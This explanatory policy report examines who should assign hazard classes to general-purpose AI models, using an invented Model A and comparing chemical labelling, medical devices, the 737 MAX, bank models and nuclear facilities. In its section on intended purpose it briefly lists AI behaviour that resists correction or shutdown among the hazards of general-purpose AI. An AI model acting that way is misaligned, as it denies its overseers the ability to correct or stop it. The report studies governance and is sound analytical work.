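# Who classifies the hazard of a general-purpose AI model, and when the class must change

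## What is a hazard class, and why give one to an AI model?

A hazard class is a category of products that could do a similar kind or amount of harm. Written criteria determine which products belong in the class, and membership brings requirements such as a warning label, a lock or a limit on sale. Regulators have long used hazard classes for chemicals, fireworks and lasers, but classes for AI models are recent. The companies that train the largest models mostly classify them by their own criteria, and the European Union has written an upper class for such models into law. People disagree about who should classify a model and when someone must reassess its class.

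### Hazard and risk

Hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, regardless of exposure or protection. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given how people use the thing and what protects them. *Article 3* of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk in much the same way, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates laser pointers. Its *Important Information for Laser Pointer Manufacturers* describes classes from I to IV, based on the amount and type of light a laser emits. Pointers may go no higher than Class IIIa, with at most 5 milliwatts of visible light. Lasers between 5 and 500 milliwatts fall in Class IIIb. A 100-milliwatt laser has the same hazard in a locked drawer as in a child's hand, but the risk is much greater in the child's hand. Risk depends on use even for a lawful pointer. The FDA considers the chance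 of injury very small when the pointer is used responsibly, because hands move and people blink or turn away from bright light.

In practice, the laser classes do count one kind of protection, the kind the maker builds in. A CD player is in Class I, the least hazardous class, because its housing normally keeps the beam inside. An AI developer can similarly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which raises the question of whether the model's hazard class should count that protection. A refusal is a weaker barrier than a casing, though. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of reliably preventing misuse among the main reasons to regulate the most capable models.

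A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts such systems with fixed-purpose ones, which a company trains for a single job such as recognising voices. The company that trains a model is its developer. EU law uses "provider" for whoever places the model on the market.

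This report uses an invented example, Model A, throughout. Model A is a language model with 500 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers that it uses to process each piece of text. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Model A can draft a contract, tutor a pupil and debug a program. It can also find unknown flaws in other people's software and write code to exploit them. That ability is a hazard even if no customer ever asks the model to use it.

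*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule of thumb for judging hazard. A model is highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Extreme harm here means on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the rule assumes misuse or misbehaviour, it assesses the model's hazard without counting on safeguards or good behaviour to reduce it.

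### From a measurement to a duty

To classify a hazard, someone gathers evidence, compares it with criteria and assigns a class, which carries duties. A medical case report, *Multimodal imaging documentation of rapid evolution of retinal changes*, shows each step. The doctors obtained the laser pointer that had injured their patient's eye and measured its beam. The manufacturer had labelled it as emitting less than 5 milliwatts, but two meters read 85 and 90 milliwatts on its original batteries, and 102.5 and 105 on new ones. All four readings fall between the 5- and 500-milliwatt limits of Class IIIb, so the pointer belonged in that class. A Class IIIb laser must have a key switch and a safety interlock, and it is illegal in the United States to promote one as a pointer.

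A test produces a finding, here a number of milliwatts, and classifying applies a rule to that finding. The people who wrote the rule had to choose where to draw the line. Fresh batteries raised the readings by roughly a fifth without changing the class, but a rise from 4.5 to 5.4 milliwatts would have changed it. Rule-makers also choose which duties to impose. According to *Incidence and long-term outcome of laser pointer maculopathy in children*, US rules allow the sale of pointers up to 5 milliwatts and European rules only up to 1. A shop can therefore sell a 3-milliwatt pointer in Ohio but not in Germany, even when regulators in both places agree on the beam's power.

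With AI models, much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Shevlane and colleagues described a similar chain, in which evaluation results go into a risk assessment that informs or binds decisions about training, release and security. Suppose testers find that Model A completes 14 of 20 hacking exercises. They cannot use that result to assign a class until someone has set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a higher class begins. Whoever writes the criteria must decide how hard the exercises should be and whether a human may help, because better testing cannot settle those questions.

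### Why intended purpose works for fireworks and fails for Model A

Much product law starts from the maker's intended purpose for a product. The FDA's 5-milliwatt limit applies to lasers that a company promotes for pointing or demonstration, while industrial lasers can lawfully be far stronger. Under the EU's rule on fireworks, *Article 6 Categories of pyrotechnic articles*, manufacturers categorise their products by type of use, or by purpose and level of hazard. Category F1 covers very low-hazard fireworks, including those for indoor use, and F2 covers low-hazard fireworks for outdoor use in confined areas. Purpose is a useful proxy for exposure because knowing what a firework is for tells you roughly who will stand near it, and how near. The maker also knows the purpose before the first sale and can record it.

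The EU AI Act carries this approach over to AI systems, which combine a model with the interface and other parts that make it usable. It puts some systems in a "high-risk" class, which brings duties such as risk management, technical documentation and registration in a public database. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's class depends largely on its intended purpose, as the provider states it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), software that grades university students is high-risk, but the same kind of software in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification is not.

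Model A is meant for almost anything. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples and marketing promote those uses. This would close a loophole, but the guidelines are not binding, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether a provider's own account of the intended use is enough to keep a system out of the class.

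Even if the rule were firm, a regulator would learn very little about hazard from it. A weak chatbot and a model that can break into a power company's network fall into the same class if their providers describe them in the same broad terms. If both providers exclude every high-risk use, both models fall into the lower class. Criminals also have no reason to respect the intended purpose. Shevlane and colleagues made this point against an early draft of the AI Act, arguing that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a domain that looks harmless. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists hazards of this sort that narrow systems do not carry, including meaningful help towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

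One proposal is therefore to classify the model itself by what it can do. EU law does this with its upper class of general-purpose models. Legislators named that class after "systemic risk" but tied the term to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it is closer to a hazard class than its name suggests.

Some legal scholars think giving a model a hazard class is mostly a mistake. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) agree that a general-purpose model has no purpose to regulate by, but they would rather regulate uses and consequences. A model that writes children's stories, legal briefs and code raises a different worry in each use. The uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), and these are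 poor stand-ins for harm. Regulating by such properties also invites evasion. When the EU regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, with comparable or perhaps greater risks.

They do accept technical criteria where regulating uses is impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and where the benefits outweigh the harms. Weapons and large-scale hacking look like strong candidates, because a penalty after the event comes too late. Biased hiring software does not, since employment law can be applied to the employer who uses it. So the argument from purpose supports a hazard class for a short list of severe harms, but gives little support to a single grade for everything a model might do wrong.

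### Five decisions inside "who classifies?"

Classifying a hazard involves five separate decisions, and the law can assign each to a different party. For comparison, in US laser law, the FDA's *Laser Products and Instruments* assigns most of the work to manufacturers, while the agency keeps control of the rules.

| Decision | Laser pointer in the United States | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | The FDA, by regulation | The developer, a legislature or a regulator |
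| Who gathers the evidence? | The manufacturer, which reports to the FDA | The developer's staff, outside testers or a government laboratory |
| Who applies the criteria? | The manufacturer, which certifies and labels the product | The developer or a public authority |
| Who can overrule the result? | The FDA, which can require repair, replacement or refund; customs can seize imports | A regulator, a court or nobody |
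| Who must reopen it? | The manufacturer, which must report defects and failures to comply | Whoever has a duty to act when the model or the evidence changes, if anyone does |

Self-classification means that the maker applies the criteria to its own product and records the class. Designation means that a public authority decides the class. The fireworks rule falls between the two, because the manufacturer picks the category and a notified body, an outside organisation with official standing to assess products, has to confirm it. Reclassification means moving a product to another class after the product or the knowledge about it has changed. People forget this decision most easily because nobody needs it on the day of release.

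Arguments about self-classification often go wrong because they overlook these differences. The term covers a laser manufacturer that classifies its own product using class limits it did not choose and cannot change. It also covers an AI developer that writes its own criteria, runs its own tests, applies the criteria to the results, and revises both criteria and tests when it sees fit, which gives it far more discretion.

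### Two ways to get the class wrong

Under-classification places a product in a lower class than its hazard warrants. The pointer in the case report is one example, and it was not an isolated case. The US standards institute NIST tested randomly selected pointers that their makers had labelled Class IIIa or the international equivalent. About half emitted at least twice the legal limit at one or more wavelengths, and the strongest reached 66.5 milliwatts. Inside Science reported that NIST tested 122 pointers and that 90 percent of the green ones broke the federal rules. One of the people who ran the test attributed the problem to inaccurate or insufficient labelling. He also recalled a fifteen-year-old who bought a pointer online, bounced the beam off a mirror and suffered permanent lesions in both retinas.

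A class can be too low even when the developer applies the criteria correctly, because the criteria themselves can miss a hazard. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein-biology model whose status under EU law is ambiguous, partly because the Commission's guidelines describe general-purpose models in terms of language abilities. If the paper is right about the hazard, an honest developer could follow the guidelines and still leave the model outside the upper class.

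Over-classification is the reverse error. Wang and colleagues give the example of a compute threshold that captures climate models only because they need a lot of computing. The developer then pays for controls that protect nobody, and customers wait longer for the model or go without it. Anderljung and colleagues favoured regulation but warned that too much of it could stifle innovation. Decision-makers sometimes accept this error on purpose through precautionary classification, which places a model in the higher class because the evidence cannot rule that class out.

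Classifying a model's hazard too low harms different people than classifying it too high. If the class is too low, the developer saves money while users and bystanders bear the danger. If it is too high, the developer and its customers bear most of the expense. The developer of an over-classified model knows it has a grievance and has lawyers to press it, but the future victims of an under-classified model don't know who they are. Complaints alone will therefore correct over-classification more reliably than under-classification.

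### The developer's knowledge and the developer's interest

Model A's developer knows it better than anyone else. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for internal evaluation, because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than outsiders who use a programming interface. But the developer also benefits from a low class, which means fewer controls and an earlier launch. Even a developer acting in good faith may choose too low a class, because test results near a threshold can be read in more than one way and a team with a launch date has a reason to prefer the reading that gives the lower class. The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected.

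A regulator's revenue doesn't depend on which class it assigns, but it has other interests. Officials may take more blame for allowing a disaster than for holding back a useful product, which favours a high class, while a government that wants AI investment may favour a low one. The regulator's larger handicap is that, without a legal right to more information, it sees only what the developer chooses to show. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. Many governments are in an even weaker position because they must govern foreign companies' models, which they can neither license nor tax.

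Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently. This concession is more interesting because several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper notes that not every contributor endorses every claim. They argued from incentives in 2023, when there was little record of AI classification to check the argument against.

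As a compromise, the Commission's draft has providers assess their own high-risk systems under the supervision of national authorities. How effective this supervision is depends on whether the authorities can see the evidence behind the class and have the skill and legal power to change the class.

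## How do chemical suppliers classify their own products?

Chemical suppliers in the EU classify most of their own products, using criteria that public bodies wrote. They file the results in a public database, and the authorities can overrule them on the most serious hazards. AI developers have no scheme as settled as this one, so its record is useful evidence of what self-classification needs and how it fails.

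### The criteria

The United Nations adopted the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) in 2002. Its criteria and standard labels are non-binding, and countries can adopt only some of them. By 2021, 83 countries had implemented the GHS, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). The EU did so through its Regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), which binds every supplier in the single market.

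Chemical law uses "class" for a kind of harm, such as acute toxicity, and "category" for its severity, with Category 1 the most severe. Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, in *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* (2024), counted criteria for 17 physical hazards, 11 hazards to human health, four to the environment and one to the ozone layer. A substance gets a separate classification for each hazard it has, and these are not combined into an overall grade. Petrol, for example, has separate classifications because it catches fire, can cause cancer and harms aquatic life.

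### From data to label

A supplier starts by collecting the available information on each hazard, such as laboratory tests, published studies, reports of poisonings and data on closely related substances. CLP itself does not require new tests. Kättström and colleagues point out that it contains criteria for carcinogens but does not require anyone to test for cancer. A separate regulation, REACH, requires companies to register the substances they produce or import in larger quantities and to submit safety data on them.

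The supplier then judges how far to trust each piece of information. Suppose a company makes an invented liquid, Solvent S. In one rat study, which followed a standard protocol, half the animals died at a dose of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An older study, with fewer animals and a less pure sample, put the figure at 70. The company has to decide which number to use before it can compare anything with the criteria. For poisoning by mouth, the criteria are these:

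| Category | Toxicity estimate (mg per kg of body weight) | Wording on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Danger: toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Warning: harmful if swallowed |

A lower number means a stronger poison, because less of it kills. At 40 milligrams Solvent S falls in Category 2, and at 70 it would fall in Category 3. The company has good grounds for using 40, but a competitor that sells the same solvent might honestly weigh the two studies differently. The UN system also has a Category 5, for estimates up to 5,000 milligrams, which the EU left out, so a weak poison can have a category in one country and none in another.

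Once the company has settled on Category 2, the regulation prescribes most of the label, including the skull and crossbones, the signal word and the hazard statement. Some hazards also require child-resistant packaging, according to the European Commission's overview of the rules.

A substance's hazard category triggers legal duties beyond labelling. Kättström and colleagues searched EU chemicals law and found duties that depend on CLP criteria in 20 regulations and directives. Of these, 19 impose duties for substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, and seven ban the use of such substances or exposure to them in some setting. For example, toymakers may not use carcinogens, and employers must keep the medical records of exposed workers for at least 40 years. Only four of the 20 laws contain duties that apply only after an official classification. In most cases the supplier's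 own classification is enough to trigger the duties, so a supplier that classifies its substance as a carcinogen may lose several markets.

Finally, the supplier notifies the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which maintains a public inventory of classifications. The European Commission (2022), in an annex to its impact assessment, reported that the inventory held about 206,000 substances in December 2021. A supplier that classifies a substance for some hazards but not others must tell ECHA whether it had no data, inconclusive data, or good data showing that the substance does not meet the criteria. The public version of the inventory left this explanation out, so readers could not tell whether a substance with no cancer classification had passed a test or had never been tested.

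### When the recipe changes

Most chemical products are mixtures, and nobody wants to poison rats with every new recipe. For acute toxicity, suppliers can instead calculate an estimate for the mixture from its ingredients:

100 / (estimate for the mixture) = the sum, over all toxic ingredients, of (percentage in the mixture / estimate for the ingredient)

Suppose a company sells a metal cleaner that is 10 percent Solvent S and 90 percent water. The water adds nothing to the sum, and the solvent adds 10/40, or 0.25. Dividing 100 by 0.25 gives 400 milligrams per kilogram, which puts the cleaner in Category 4, two categories less hazardous than the pure solvent.

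To make the cleaner stronger, the company doubles the solvent to 20 percent. The sum is now 20/40, or 0.5, and the estimate drops to 200. That puts the cleaner in Category 3, and the label changes from an exclamation mark to a skull and crossbones. The category changes at a little over 13 percent solvent. At 13 percent the estimate is 308, which is still Category 4, and at 14 percent it is 286, which is Category 3. The company can calculate this before mixing the cleaner, and so can an inspector who knows the recipe.

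The rules also cover ingredients that nobody has tested. Suppose an untested additive replaces some of the water in the original cleaner, so that the mixture is 10 percent solvent and 30 percent additive. When untested ingredients make up more than a tenth of a mixture, the supplier subtracts their share from the 100 in the formula. The estimate becomes 70 divided by 0.25, or 280, and the cleaner moves up to Category 3. The supplier is in effect assuming that the additive is as toxic as the rest of the mixture. The additive could be far more toxic than that, but the supplier cannot treat missing data as proof of safety. The supplier must also state on the label what percentage of the mixture has unknown toxicity.

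### When the authorities decide instead

For some hazards, the EU sets a harmonised classification, which binds every supplier and overrides self-classification. Suppliers still classify any hazard that the harmonised classification does not cover. The EU concentrates on substances that cause cancer, mutations, reproductive harm or airway allergies, but it can add other hazards if someone justifies doing so. Active ingredients in pesticides and biocides must go through harmonised classification for every hazard.

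A national authority usually makes the proposal, although a manufacturer, importer or user of the substance can do so in some cases. The 2024 revision of CLP also lets the European Commission initiate one. The proposal goes to ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, whose members are chosen for their expertise and must declare conflicts of interest. The committee compares the evidence with the same criteria that suppliers use and adopts an opinion. It seeks consensus, and if it can't reach one, it publishes the reasons of both the majority and the minority. The Commission then decides whether to add the classification to the binding list, taking account of comments from member states and others.

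This lets the authorities correct a supplier, but only on a few substances at a time. Of the 206,000 substances in the inventory in 2021, about 4,500 had a harmonised classification. Kättström and colleagues report that the EU adopted 48 harmonised classifications in 2020 and that each took six to seven years. A more recent draft would add 38 entries and change 10, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU: Changes to harmonized classification and labelling of certain substances* (2025). Suppliers then get time to adjust. According to CIRS Group's *EU revises Annex VI of CLP regulation*, one update of the list binds them only from February 2027, though they may apply it earlier.

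The process is slow only partly because of money. The European Commission estimated that a complex case cost ECHA about €95,000 in full, which is small compared with the value of many chemical markets. It also estimated that a team of five could prepare 12 or 13 proposals a year. But the committee was already working at full capacity, so more proposals would have lengthened the queue.

Evidence was also hard to get. Outside contractors who drafted proposals often found that companies' study summaries lacked the detail they needed, and obtaining the full reports could take a long time. Even a public authority with a clear legal right to set the class may depend on the supplier for the data.

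### When new information appears

Suppliers must review a classification when new scientific or technical developments bear on it. The 2024 revision added deadlines for acting on a changed classification. According to CMS's *Updated EU chemicals labelling and packaging CLP regulation*, a law firm's summary, a supplier must update the label as soon as it can, within six months if the new classification is more severe and within 18 months for other changes. CIRS Group's *EU revised CLP regulation officially comes into effect* adds that suppliers must update their inventory entries within six months of changing a classification.

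The six-month deadline for updating a label begins when the supplier obtains the results of its new evaluation, according to H2Compliance's *EU CLP labelling guidance*. A supplier that ignores an alarming study therefore breaks the duty to review but never triggers the label deadline, and outsiders will struggle to notice the breach.

ECHA's *A study to gather insights on the drivers, barriers, costs and benefits* (2017) gives this worry some support. Consultants surveyed about 240 companies and other organisations that deal with chemical registration. Of the respondents, 68 percent had no system for spotting new data that might require an update to their REACH files, and 61 percent had never taken part in updating an inventory entry, though some of them may have had nothing to update. The consultants also found that many in the industry regarded registration as the end of the process. One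 safety manager said it was hard to persuade his board to pay for updates once the company had its registration number.

The consultants recommended requiring companies to review their data at fixed intervals, perhaps every three years, and to confirm that the data were still correct if nothing had changed. But of the incentives respondents were asked about, periodic updating received the most "no importance" ratings, while easier software received the most "high importance" ratings.

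In November 2025 the EU postponed several of the 2024 requirements. GHS Pictograms, a reference website, gives 2028 as the new date for some of the rules on label format. The relabelling deadlines may have moved as well, since APA Engineering, a vendor that also described the delay, lists them among the main changes of 2024.

### How often do suppliers disagree?

The Commission's impact assessment reports a particularly high number of incorrect or obsolete entries in the inventory, along with conflicting classifications of the same substance. It adds that in 2017, 59 percent of companies "had multiple notified classifications for a single substance". Read literally, this means most companies had given conflicting classifications of their own products.

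The figure comes from the ECHA survey, in which consultants asked respondents whether they had seen differing entries for the same substance in the inventory, and 59 percent said yes. The Commission's annex correctly describes these as companies that "had seen" multiple classifications. A company could have answered yes after seeing one conflict among thousands of consistent entries, so we can infer almost nothing from the figure about how common conflicts are.

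Counting substances is more informative. In ECHA's data for 2021, 78.4 percent of substances had a single classification and 97.6 percent had five or fewer. Roughly 44,500 substances had more than one classification, and nearly 5,000 had more than five. The 2021 count is not comparable with the 2017 survey, although the impact assessment treats it as an improvement. A better comparison is with 2015, when 25 percent of self-classified substances had diverging classifications. If ECHA counted in a similar way both times, that share fell by three or four percentage points in six years.

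These figures are not error rates, because two suppliers can rightly classify the same substance differently if one sells it with a hazardous impurity or in another physical form. Agreement is also weak evidence that a classification is correct. Some substances may have a single classification only because one company notified them. About a third of notifications come from groups, averaging 44 companies each, and a group that files one wrong classification counts as perfect agreement. ECHA does not verify the notifications, and in 2022 it had no legal power to correct or delete even obvious mistakes.

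Some of the disagreement is about judgement rather than chemistry. The most common explanation for diverging entries in the survey, at 28 percent, was that companies could not agree on how to apply the criteria or on the correct result. Over 80 percent of the differences in the 2021 data concerned health hazards, where suppliers have to interpret studies. Kättström and colleagues also discuss the variation between suppliers, but they rely on earlier official reports rather than their own measurements. They point out that companies that reach different conclusions about the same substance may then follow different legal duties.

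The law already required suppliers to "make every effort" to agree. In 2015 ECHA contacted 3,985 companies that had notified 97 substances and invited them to settle their differences on an online platform. Fewer than 5 percent used it. The number of notifications fell by almost 1,000, but the number of different classifications did not fall, and ECHA closed the platform. Companies had no obligation to reach agreement, and the public inventory did not show who had filed the competing entries. Under the 2024 revision, suppliers who depart from an existing classification are asked to give reasons, according to CIRS Group. This will make disagreements easier to understand but won't settle them.

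It is also hard to say whether suppliers more often under-classify or over-classify their products. The Health and Environment Alliance (HEAL, 2023), a campaign group, argued that under-classification was common and that legislators worried too much about over-classification. This fits suppliers' incentives, but HEAL stated it as a view, and the inventory figures can't confirm it because they show that suppliers differ but not who is right.

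Even careful suppliers cannot classify a hazard if the rules have no criteria for it. For most of the time it has been in force, CLP had no class for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, or for certain chemicals that persist in the environment. The EU added such classes after scientists had raised concerns for some 15 years. Before it did, ECHA estimated, with great uncertainty, that at least 1,650 substances might have these properties, while the authorities had confirmed only 67 since 2008. At the 2020 pace of 48 harmonised classifications a year, classifying all 1,650 would take the authorities more than three decades, so they still need suppliers to do most of the classifying.

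### What AI developers would have to do without

Despite these faults, the scheme gives hundreds of thousands of substances a classification that others can look up and challenge. Standard tests make much of this possible. Two laboratories can follow the same protocol for acute toxicity and report the result in the same unit, and anyone can find the category in the table. There is no such protocol or table for Model A's score of 14 out of 20 on hacking exercises. The formula for chemical mixtures is only an approximation, since ingredients can interact, but the maker of the metal cleaner could use it to work out what would happen at 14 percent. Model A's developer has no such formula for adding the model's score to a web browser's, so it would have to test the two together to find their combined hazard.

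Chemicals also stay the same, so Solvent S will be as poisonous in ten years as it is today, and its supplier mainly has to watch for new studies and new recipes. But Model A's developer may retrain the model within months, and customers can connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it.

A public inventory would be the easiest part to copy, but on its own it would be less useful for AI than it is for chemicals. The chemical inventory reveals conflicting classifications because many companies sell the same substance and each must classify it. Model A has only one developer. An inventory of AI models could therefore show a single classification for every model, a perfect score by ECHA's measure, even if every classification were too low. Disagreements would appear only if someone other than the developer classified the same model.

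## How well has self-classification worked in other industries?

Chemical suppliers usually classify their own products without prior approval. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft, banks and nuclear facilities keep more control, but companies in these industries have still ended up with classes that were too low. The regulator often had the power to correct the class but relied on the company for the evidence.

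| | Who writes the criteria? | Who applies them? | Who can overrule the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | The FDA, which assigns each type of device to a class | The maker, by finding the type its device belongs to | The FDA |
| Medical devices, EU | Legislators | The maker, with an outside check for higher classes | National authorities |
| Aircraft systems, US | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The manufacturer, partly through staff who act for the FAA | The FAA |
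| Bank loans | Legislators and banking regulators | The bank, using its own model | The bank's supervisor |
| US Department of Energy nuclear facilities | The department | The contractor that runs the facility | The department |

### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II and pacemakers in Class III, the highest. The maker of a Class III device normally needs clinical evidence and the FDA's approval before selling it. A device unlike any earlier one starts in Class III, and its maker has to persuade the FDA that a lower class is enough.

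Classifying products by type can go wrong when an old type is put to a new use. Surgeons had long repaired hernias with mesh, which the FDA had put in Class II. From 2002 the FDA let companies sell mesh for repairing prolapsed pelvic organs through the vagina, also in Class II, because it resembled mesh already on the market. The FDA warned of complications in 2008, and in 2011 it said that serious ones were not rare. It moved the product to Class III in January 2016, and in April 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it. The FDA could change the class without the makers' consent, but it took more than seven years after its first warning to do so.

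In the EU, the maker of a medical device classifies it first, using written rules based on factors such as how long the device stays in the body. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must check devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III. If the notified body and the maker disagree about the class, a national authority decides. Most Class I devices go on sale without this check. The system is therefore weakest against the most serious under-classification, because a device wrongly placed in Class I may never reach a notified body, while one wrongly placed in IIa instead of IIb still will.

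Software adds a difficulty because makers keep changing it. National Law Review notes that AI software in medical devices may need repeated adjustments by design, and a new application for every adjustment would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses this. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the maker's plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. Some other changes still need a new application.

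Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if each version finds at least 92 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the last. Under that plan, the company could not release a version that found only 91 percent. If it wanted the software to detect pneumonia as well, it would have to go back to the FDA.

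Such a plan is attractive because the FDA and the maker agree on the limits before the maker has a finished update and a launch date to defend. But a plan covers only what the maker can foresee. The final guidance dates from August 2025, so there is little record yet of how faithfully makers follow their plans.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers classify each way a system can fail as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA's guidance gives a tolerable frequency for each class, such as about once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one. A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophic failure. The class therefore determines how many backups the manufacturer has to build.

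The FAA cannot check every system itself, so it authorises some of aircraft manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees decided whether many designs met the FAA's rules, while Boeing paid their salaries.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing classed the hazard of an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it.

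Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator, but the National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the tests had not reproduced the underlying fault. The simulator pilots therefore did not face the other alarms that a bad sensor reading would set off, and had an easier task than a real crew would. Boeing's own files also contained a record of a simulator session in which a test pilot took about ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

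Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees at low speed, but the hazard class stayed at major. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not, so those engineers were in no position to demand a new assessment.

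The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, and 346 people died. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

The committee's report blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote it, so its harsher judgements, such as the charge that the industry had captured the FAA, may deserve some caution. But Boeing and the FAA suggested in their own defence that the certification had complied with the rules. If it had, a manufacturer could follow the procedure and still put a deadly failure two classes too low.

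Congress changed the procedure in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about new or altered safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the related safety assessments.

### Banks and their own risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Older rules required the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for a loan to a shaky one, which made risky lending too attractive. The Basel II reform, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose between a traditional approach and one based on their own models. Under the model-based approach, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year, then puts the estimate into a formula that regulators wrote. Supervisors must approve the model first.

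Under the Basel II formula, a bank's own estimate of a borrower's chance of default can determine whether the bank must hold more or less capital than under the traditional approach. For a €1 million loan to a company with no credit rating, the traditional approach requires €80,000 of capital. With standard assumptions about the loan's length and the share lost in a default, the formula requires about €92,000 if the bank estimates a 2 percent chance of default and about €74,000 if it estimates 1 percent.

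Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, examined what German banks did with this freedom, using loan-by-loan records from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Banks adopted the model-based approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under it with loans under the old approach.

In a 2014 version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' estimates were systematically below actual default rates, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. They also found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than loans made under the traditional one. The banks charged more interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the estimates sent to supervisors indicated.

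The reform came just before the financial crisis, and a downturn alone could make honest forecasts look too optimistic. But a downturn would not easily explain another finding in the 2022 version, that banks underreported risk more when they stood to gain more from it. Large banks also benefited at the expense of smaller ones. Of the evidence on self-classification in these industries, this study comes closest to isolating the effect of the maker's interest.

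Regulators later added an output floor. Once it is fully in force, a bank's models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach implies €80 million of capital, the floor is €58 million. This prevents the largest reductions in capital without requiring anyone to prove that a model is wrong, but it does not correct smaller errors. A bank that held €74,000 against every €1 million loan in the example, when it should have held €92,000, would still be well above the floor.

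### Nuclear facilities

Contractors run the US Department of Energy's laboratories and weapons plants. A US proposal for an AI hazard scale is modeled on the department's hazard categories, which depend on how far harm could spread. Category 1 facilities could cause significant harm beyond the site, Category 2 facilities across the site, and Category 3 facilities only close by. Facilities with less potential for harm are "below Category 3".

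The contractor begins with the quantities of radioactive material. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) bases the Category 2 threshold for each material on the amount that, if released, would give a person just under 300 metres away a radiation dose of 1 rem. For Category 3 the dose is 10 rem at 30 metres. If a facility holds several materials, the contractor adds up their shares of the thresholds:

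total = the sum, over all materials, of (quantity held / threshold for that material)

A total of 1 or more puts the facility in the category. Suppose a store holds 50 curies of plutonium-238 and 100,000 curies of cobalt-60. The Category 2 thresholds are 73.7 curies for plutonium-238 and 258,000 curies for cobalt-60. Neither material reaches its threshold, but the total is 0.68 plus 0.39, or 1.07, so the store is in Category 2. If the stock varies, the contractor has to use the maximum.

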